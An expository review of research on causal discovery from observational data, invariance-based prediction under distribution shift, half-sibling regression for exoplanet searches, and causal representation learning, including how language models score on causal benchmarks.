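Y determines X only when Y takes one of its two extreme values. Subtracting any prediction based on Y from X shifts the possible values of X without changing how many there are, so the remaining noise still depends on Y. An additive noise model requires noise that is independent of its input, so none fits from Y to X.

The backward residuals average zero at every Y, so a correlation would not detect the dependence. HSIC, with the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, is about 0.001. This is about five times the average of 0.0002 that shuffling the residuals would give with 300 observations.

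The main exception is a linear function with Gaussian cause and noise. Let X and N be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X + N. The best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the residual (X − N)/2. This residual has zero covariance with Y, and because the two are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. Both directions therefore pass, however much data one has. If the function is linear but the cause or the noise is not Gaussian, the direction is identifiable, and an earlier method called LiNGAM relies on this. The direction is also identifiable if the function is nonlinear, apart from a few special combinations of function and distributions.

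In practice, regression errors leave some trace of X in the residuals even when the model is true, so the usual HSIC threshold may reject the correct direction. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, knew of no theory for setting a better threshold, so they compared the two directions and chose the one whose residuals depended less on the input. They proved that a version of this method finds the right direction with enough data, provided that an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction and the regression error shrinks to zero. However, the method always picks a direction, so it can no longer avoid wrong answers by abstaining.

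### When there is no noise

If Y is an invertible function of X with no noise, the residuals are zero in both directions, so the test can't distinguish cause from effect. The department's method for this case starts from a more general principle, called independent causal mechanisms, that the processes generating a system's variables don't influence or contain information about one another. For instance, Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both. Knowing how many weather stations are at each altitude also tells us nothing about that physics.

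For two variables, the principle implies that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the function that turns it into the effect. The information-geometric method tests for violations of this. It rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and then, for an increasing function f from X to Y, averages ln f′(X), the logarithm of the slope, over the observed values of X. If the average is negative, the method infers that X is the cause.

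For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X², the slope is 2X, and the average of ln 2X is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The average log slope of the inverse function, from Y back to X, is about +0.31, so the method identifies X as the cause. The curve is flat near zero, so many values of X map to a narrow range of small Y. The distribution of Y is therefore densest exactly where the inverse function is steepest. If Y were the cause, that match would be a coincidence, which is unlikely under the principle but not impossible.

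The inferred causal direction can also depend on how the variables are scaled. Mapping both to the range from 0 to 1 means comparing their distributions with a uniform one. Giving both the same variance and comparing them with a Gaussian instead may reverse the answer.

### A hundred pairs with known answers

To test how well such methods work on real data, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. In each pair, they had reason to believe they knew which variable was the cause. One pair is the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, and several link the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail, to different measures of their weight. These measures are so closely related that the pairs hardly count as separate tests, so each dataset counted equally in the results, which leaves the equivalent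 of 37 pairs. The comparison left out five pairs in which a variable had more than one dimension.

The original additive noise method chose the right direction for 63 ± 10 per cent of the weighted pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A variant that measures dependence through entropy reached 69 ± 10 per cent, but the difference is well within the margin of error. With 37 independent pairs, guessing would reach 63 per cent accuracy between 5 and 10 per cent of the time, and Mooij and colleagues had tried 37 methods. They estimated that, after correcting for the number of methods, an accuracy of 65 per cent would need about 120 weighted pairs to be statistically significant. Luck is a less likely explanation because the more confident decisions were right more often, and the HSIC-based methods also did better than chance on four kinds of simulated data. Even so, the error rate is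 too high to justify acting on the method's decision about a single pair.

The information-geometric results were much less stable. Earlier work had reported an accuracy of around 80 per cent on a smaller collection. On the 100 pairs, the original versions did better than chance but well below 80 per cent, and those using the uniform reference fell to chance when Mooij and colleagues added noise a billion times smaller than the spread of the data. Rounding is a likely cause. One version estimates slopes from the gaps between neighbouring values, and rounded data contain many repeated values with no gap between them. Adding slight noise creates tiny gaps, whose logarithms can dominate the average. HSIC was hardly affected by rounding or added noise.

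One of the information-geometric variants that did best on the real pairs amounted to a simple rule that the effect is the variable with the smaller standard deviation relative to its range. The rule did no better than chance on simulated data, so its success on the real pairs may reflect a peculiarity of that collection. Mooij and colleagues could not explain why some of these methods worked on the real pairs.

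### Objections to the method

The most serious practical problem is a hidden common cause. A method that must pick either X or Y as the cause will do so even if a third variable drives both. Mooij and colleagues simulated pairs in which X did affect Y but a hidden variable influenced both about as strongly, and the HSIC-based methods still found the direction reasonably often. They did not claim that these methods can distinguish a causal effect from a common cause, which is what epidemiologists and economists usually need to do. Abstaining when neither direction fits gives some protection. The department has also extended additive noise models to detect hidden common causes, but only in certain cases.

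A deeper objection is that the data cannot verify the assumption behind the inference. They can show that an additive-noise model fits in only one direction, but not that this direction is the causal one. Mooij and colleagues accept this and call their principle an empirical assumption, a form of Occam's razor. Schölkopf points out that ordinary machine learning also depends on assumptions about functions. That is true, but a classifier with a bad assumption will make visible errors on held-out data, whereas a model with the wrong causal direction can fit held-out data perfectly, and only an intervention or outside knowledge would reveal the mistake. The small benchmark is therefore the main evidence for the assumption.

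Simulated data are plentiful, but the way they are generated can reveal which variables are causes. Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed in 2021 that in many simulated benchmarks the variance grows from causes to effects, because each step adds more noise. Sorting the variables by variance then recovers much of the causal order. The worked example above has this flaw, since X has variance 2/3 and Y has variance 11/12. In real data, variance depends on the unit of measurement, and changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit more than triples it. Mooij and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling every variable to variance 1 before applying any method, although this does not rule out subtler clues of the same kind.

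### Language models and the same pairs

Language models do far better on the pairs than any of these methods, without being given the measurements. In *LMPriors* (2022), a model that received only descriptions of the variables chose the right direction for 83.5 per cent of the pairs. RECI, a later method from the department, compares regression errors and reached 58.7 per cent from the measurements alone. Combining the two gave 84.5 per cent. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported 97 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4, which worked from the names of the variables.

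These scores measure what language models have learned from text rather than their ability to infer causes from data. The benchmark's answers come from common knowledge, such as the fact that mountains are cold, which language models have read about. The pairs have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The additive noise method receives only two unlabelled columns of numbers and would work the same way on two proteins that nobody has studied. *Causal Parrots* (2023) similarly argues that high accuracy on the pairs without the data does not imply an ability to infer causes. In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), language models given simulated numbers did worse than LiNGAM, even when the prompt outlined LiNGAM's steps. LiNGAM found the direction consistently. Today's models can write and run such a method themselves, so that result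 is probably out of date. Knowledge from text is still useful to researchers when it exists.

Zhijing Jin, Schölkopf and others built two tests that rely less on such knowledge. In one of them, Corr2Cause, each example describes in words which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the task is to decide whether a causal claim follows. The test has more than 200,000 examples, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). For example, if A and B are independent and both are correlated with C, the claim that A causes C is valid. The same claim is not valid if A and B are correlated but independent given C, because other causal structures fit equally well.

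Only about 15 per cent of the claims are valid, so the usual score is F1, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are right. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random answers. One smaller model scored 95 after training on examples from the test's generator, but only 55 when the questions were reworded. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) had more success with OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. It scored 66 with a single prompt that listed the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm, and 84 when each step had its own prompt. Following a known algorithm on error-free statements is easier than inferring causes from a finite sample, but it requires more than recalling facts.

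According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and it provides the causal graph and the relevant probabilities. It therefore tests reasoning with a causal model, not the discovery of one. GPT-4 originally answered 62.0 per cent correctly, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on newly generated questions, GPT-5.5 with reasoning reached 94.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5 per cent.

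Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 86.8 per cent using features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and whether the first probability was larger than the second. Deleting the background and the causal graph from the questions lowered the scores of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. When the probabilities were deleted instead, the answer was impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

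Their own results are good evidence against this as a full explanation. On one group of 960 counterfactual questions, the random forest scored 48.6 per cent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0 per cent. The shortcuts the random forest used cannot explain GPT-5.5's score, though other shortcuts might. On CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals, GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3 per cent with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, so that test seems to have shortcuts of its own, which the models were not using.

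## Using causal structure to make predictions hold when conditions change

The guarantees of statistical learning theory no longer hold when new data come from a different distribution than the training data. Schölkopf argued in 2019 that machine learning had succeeded partly because its tasks were i.i.d., or because researchers had made them so by collecting the right training data. An image classifier of that time might fail to recognize a cow on a beach if its training photographs rarely showed cows on sand.

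The department looked for the parts of a distribution that stay the same when conditions change. For the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, the joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T is the product of p(A), which differs between the countries, and p(T | A), the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, which is much the same in both. The factorization p(T)p(A | T) is equally valid mathematically, but both of its factors differ between the countries.

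Suppose that in each of two countries, 10 per cent of low-altitude weather stations and 90 per cent of high-altitude ones are cold. If a fifth of the stations are high in one country and three-fifths in the other, then high stations make up 69 per cent of the cold stations in the first and 93 per cent in the second. A rule that predicts temperature from altitude therefore works in both countries, but a rule that predicts altitude from temperature must be adjusted for each. Schölkopf's more general hypothesis is that a small change in conditions usually alters only a few causal mechanisms, so a model made of those mechanisms should need few changes.

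### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues worked out what this means for ordinary prediction tasks. In causal prediction, the inputs X are causes of the target Y, and in anticausal prediction they are its effects. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal because the digit the writer intends to write (Y) causes the image (X).

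In causal prediction, p(Y | X) should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. The trained model may still need adjusting, since with limited data it may fit well only where the training inputs were common. In anticausal prediction, p(X | Y) is stable instead. If the class frequencies change, Bayes' rule combines the old p(X | Y) with the new frequencies to give the new p(Y | X). The 93 per cent above follows from the share of high stations in this way.

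The 2012 paper also made a prediction about semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a small labelled training set. Unlabelled inputs give information only about p(X). If X causes Y, p(X) contains no information about p(Y | X), so the extra inputs should not help. If Y causes X, the two distributions may be related, and the extra inputs may help. For instance, images of 1s and 7s form two clusters, and unlabelled images help to locate the gap between them, where the boundary probably belongs. This benefit is not guaranteed, as *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains.

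To test the forecast, Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed three published comparisons, sorting the datasets by their own judgement of the causal direction. In the regression tasks, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value the test can produce with seven datasets) and made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The classification results were consistent with this but included only four causal datasets. Schölkopf and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) later reported the same pattern for language tasks.

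The forecast concerns the true p(Y | X), which practical models only approximate. A straight line fitted to a curved relation must be wrong somewhere, and unlabelled inputs show where accuracy matters most, so they can help somewhat even in causal prediction.

### When the causal predictor wins

If only the causes of Y have a stable relation to it, one might train on the causes alone. This has a price. Let X₁ cause Y and Y cause X₂, with

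Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M,

where the noise terms N and M are independent with mean zero. In training, N has variance 1 and M has variance 0.25. The best predictor from X₁ alone is X₁ itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best linear predictor from both is 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂, which gives most weight to X₂ because it is the less noisy guide to Y. Its error is 0.2N − 0.8M, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64v, where v is the variance of M. In training this is 0.2.

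| Variance v in the new conditions | X₁ alone | Trained on both | Retrained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.60 | 0.80 |

The causal predictor has the lower error only when v exceeds 1.5, six times its training value. Even at v = 4, X₂ is informative, and the trained predictor does worse because it gives X₂ too much weight. The theoretical argument for causal predictors concerns worst-case error. If v can grow without limit, any fixed predictor that uses X₂ can have an arbitrarily large error, while the error from predicting with X₁ alone stays at 1.

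Users rarely know which features are causes of Y. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and two co-authors published in 2016, is a method for inferring them from several training environments, such as different hospitals. It tests whether each set of features has the same relation to Y in all environments, and returns the features that appear in every set that passes. If the environments in the example differ in v and in the distribution of X₁, only the set containing X₁ alone passes. But if they differ only in v, the distribution of Y is the same in all of them, so the empty set also passes and the method returns no features.

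*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens often in practice. On the paper's gene-expression data, the method accepted no set of genes. A later approach, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns a representation of the data instead of selecting features. The same final predictor must be the best one for that representation in every training environment.

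### Sixteen tests on real data

The most direct test of these ideas came from another department of the same institute. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting, each with a natural shift, for example between groups of people. For each task, they used published research to pick a set of features that almost certainly influence the target, and a broader set that arguably do. For diabetes, the first set included education and past smoking, and the second added obesity and diet. They classed high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes.

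In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate in both the original and the new domain, within the margin of error. Their accuracy did not fall more steeply than that of the causal models, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the target. These effects predicted the target no better than a constant guess in the original domain, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

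Some of the causal sets had only four or five features, and in seven tasks the resulting models often did little more than predict the most common answer. Choosing features by hand also leaves room for mistakes. But Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random sets of features per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The few exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause. In the eight tasks where the comparison was possible, IRM and four other causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the broader causal set.

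Earlier work had given reasons for doubt. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that no specialised method consistently beat ordinary training on shifted image datasets. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* noted that some papers on invariance did not compare their methods with the usual non-causal ones.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tests did not meet the theory's conditions. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. In the income task, these included race and place of birth. Many non-causal features had a relation to the target that hardly changed. Either the causal labels were wrong or some causes were unmeasured.

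*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) also gives unmeasured causes as the explanation. In the worked example, such causes can reverse the ranking of the two predictors. Suppose an unrecorded influence raises Y by c in the new domain. The causal predictor misses this entirely, so its error becomes 1 + c². X₂ rises with Y, so the error of the predictor trained on both variables is only 0.2 + 0.04c². With c = 2, the errors are 5 and 0.36. In the experiments that Reddy and colleagues summarise in their slides, *When Shifts Happen*, boosted decision trees reached 69.9 per cent accuracy in new domains with the causal features and 77.0 per cent with all features.

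These replies defend the theory, which Nastl and Hardt had not disputed, but they do not justify the advice to use only causal features. A user usually can't tell whether the data include all the important causes, and causal relations are not always stable. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) argues that a dataset is a proper test of causal methods only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. That standard is fair for testing the theory, but someone choosing a method also needs to know how often such reversals happen, and none of the 16 tasks had one strong enough for the causal features to predict best. More favourable results come from *Causally-informed Deep Learning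 towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), which reports high accuracy from causal variables alone for a model trained on patients up to 75 and tested on older ones. The study also split patients by admission date, but both shifts are within critical care, so it does little to change the overall conclusion.

### A few new labels, or more varied data

Often the user can label a few cases from the new domain and use them to choose between candidate predictors. Kostin and colleagues studied this for linear models. Choosing reliably between two predictors takes a number of labelled cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new domain. They proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. When Δ is small, the choice is hard, but a wrong choice adds little error. In one of their simulations, four labelled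 cases were too few for shifts of medium size, and eight gave much smaller errors. Even incomplete causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidates.

Another option is to train on more varied data. In the worked example, suppose that half the training data have v = 0.25 and half have v = 1.75, so the average is 1. The best linear predictor for the pooled data gives equal weight to X₁ and X₂, and its error is 0.25 + 0.25v. The causal predictor now has a smaller error only when v exceeds 3, which is double the earlier threshold. This improvement doesn't require specifying a causal model, but it raises the error under the original conditions from 0.2 to 0.31.

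In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that pre-training and data augmentation had made image models more robust, but repeated the argument that these methods might not be enough without a causal model. The same year, OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP matched an older network's 76 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and scored 60 per cent on sketches of the same categories, where the older network scored 25 per cent. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues traced this robustness mainly to the variety of the training images. The web contains many sketches, so they were probably much less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained only on photographs.

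The department's statements from 2019 to 2021 about what machine learning could not do are therefore best read as descriptions of the systems of that time. Varied data have no such effect on a shift that the training data do not cover at all, and there the causal argument still applies. But as of 2026, Kostin and colleagues write that ordinary training still often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks, because it is usually impossible to tell from the available environments which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict poorly.

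### Removing a telescope's noise

Causal structure has been more useful where researchers knew it from physics. NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of about 150,000 stars to detect the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of one. Errors from the instrument were often far larger than the dimming. Schölkopf and his collaborators at New York University noticed that measurements of stars light years apart contained similar noise. The stars could not have influenced one another, so the shared noise had to come from the telescope.

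*Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (2015) describes a method called half-sibling regression. The measured brightness of a star is Y = Q + f(N), where Q is the signal of interest and N is the state of the instrument. The measurements X of other stars also depend on N but contain no information about Q. X and Y are called "half-siblings" because they share one parent, N. The method predicts Y from X and subtracts the prediction. Any part of Y that X can predict must come from the instrument, so the remainder is an estimate of Q, up to a constant.

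One other star is not enough to remove the instrument's contribution if that star is itself noisy. If the instrument's contribution and each star's own noise are independent Gaussians of variance 1 and add together, using k other stars leaves 1/(k + 1) of the instrument's variance in the estimate, or half with one star and 1 per cent with 99.

The method helped find 36 planet candidates, according to Schölkopf, and astronomers later confirmed 21 of them as planets. One was K2-18b, where astronomers reported water vapour in 2019, although later observations suggested the signal came from methane. *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) adapted the method to direct images, in which a planet's faint light adds to the glare of its star.

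The method goes wrong if the signals themselves are related. Shankar, Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Three-quarter Sibling Regression for Denoising Observational Data*, give the example of counting species whose numbers depend on common causes. Predicting one moth species from another and subtracting the result would remove a real rise in both, along with any counting error caused by a bright moon. Their version corrects for common causes only if they have been recorded.

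*Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023), also from the department, uses a regression's errors to learn about a cause of the target, Z, that is missing from the training data but available where the model will be used. For instance, one hospital may not have run a blood test that another one does. Z still affects the first hospital's outcomes, so it also affects the errors of any model trained there. If Z has a skewed distribution and the remaining noise is symmetric, the skew of the errors shows how strongly the outcome responds to Z. Under such assumptions, one can learn something about a variable's effect without observing it together with the target.

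### Finding the causal variables in raw data

All these methods start from variables that someone has already defined, such as altitude or brightness. But a photograph consists of pixels, and it makes little sense to ask what a single pixel causes. In their 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues used the term "causal representation learning" for the task of discovering high-level causal variables in such data, and called it a central problem for AI.

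A simpler version of the task assumes that the underlying factors are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, whose co-authors include Schölkopf, proved that even this is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose that the brightness Z₁ and the size Z₂ of a shape are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

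W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and they determine the image just as completely. Both descriptions imply exactly the same distribution of images, so no number of images can show which pair is the real one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They found no way to identify the well-separated models without some labels, and separating the factors better did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. The second finding was more damaging because needing fewer examples was one of the main reasons for wanting such representations. In a longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they added that different measures of separation did not always agree.

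Later theorems avoid the impossibility by assuming more than one kind of data. Suppose a second set of images comes from an intervention that raised only the average brightness. This intervention changes one factor in the Z₁, Z₂ description but both factors in the W₁, W₂ description. If one knows that each intervention affected a single factor, and every factor has an intervention, one can rule out the W description.

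Simon Buchholz, Schölkopf and others proved a much more general result in 2023. It assumes that the causal variables influence one another only linearly and with Gaussian noise. The image can be a complicated function of the variables but must contain no noise, and there must be a separate environment with an intervention on each variable. Under these conditions, ideal data determine the causal graph and the variables, up to the variables' order and scale. In 2024, Dingling Yao and others proved that one can recover the factors shared by several simultaneous views of a scene, such as a camera image and a sensor reading. Their theorem allows almost any smooth distribution of the factors, but each view must be a smooth and reversible function of the factors behind it.

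Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested such methods on a real device, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera and two rotating polarising filters. The causal variables are the five settings the experimenters control: the brightness of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with the correct settings as labels could reliably predict them from the images, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

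None of the three methods they tested recovered the settings consistently. They gave Buchholz's method 60,000 images, with an intervention on each setting as the theorem requires. The average correlation between the recovered and true variables was 0.29, and the inferred causal graph varied widely from run to run. The correlation was 0.89 on noise-free images from a simulator of the same tunnel, so noise in the real images probably caused the poor results. The multiview method could not separate the two filter angles, even when one view contained an almost perfect measurement of one of the angles.

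Most of the methods also failed on the simulated data, so noise does not fully explain their failures. Gamella and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on details such as the network architecture, and that many methods had no usable public code. Their test was lenient in an important way, because they generated the settings themselves and could make them follow a linear causal model exactly. Nobody can do that for the variables behind an ordinary photograph.
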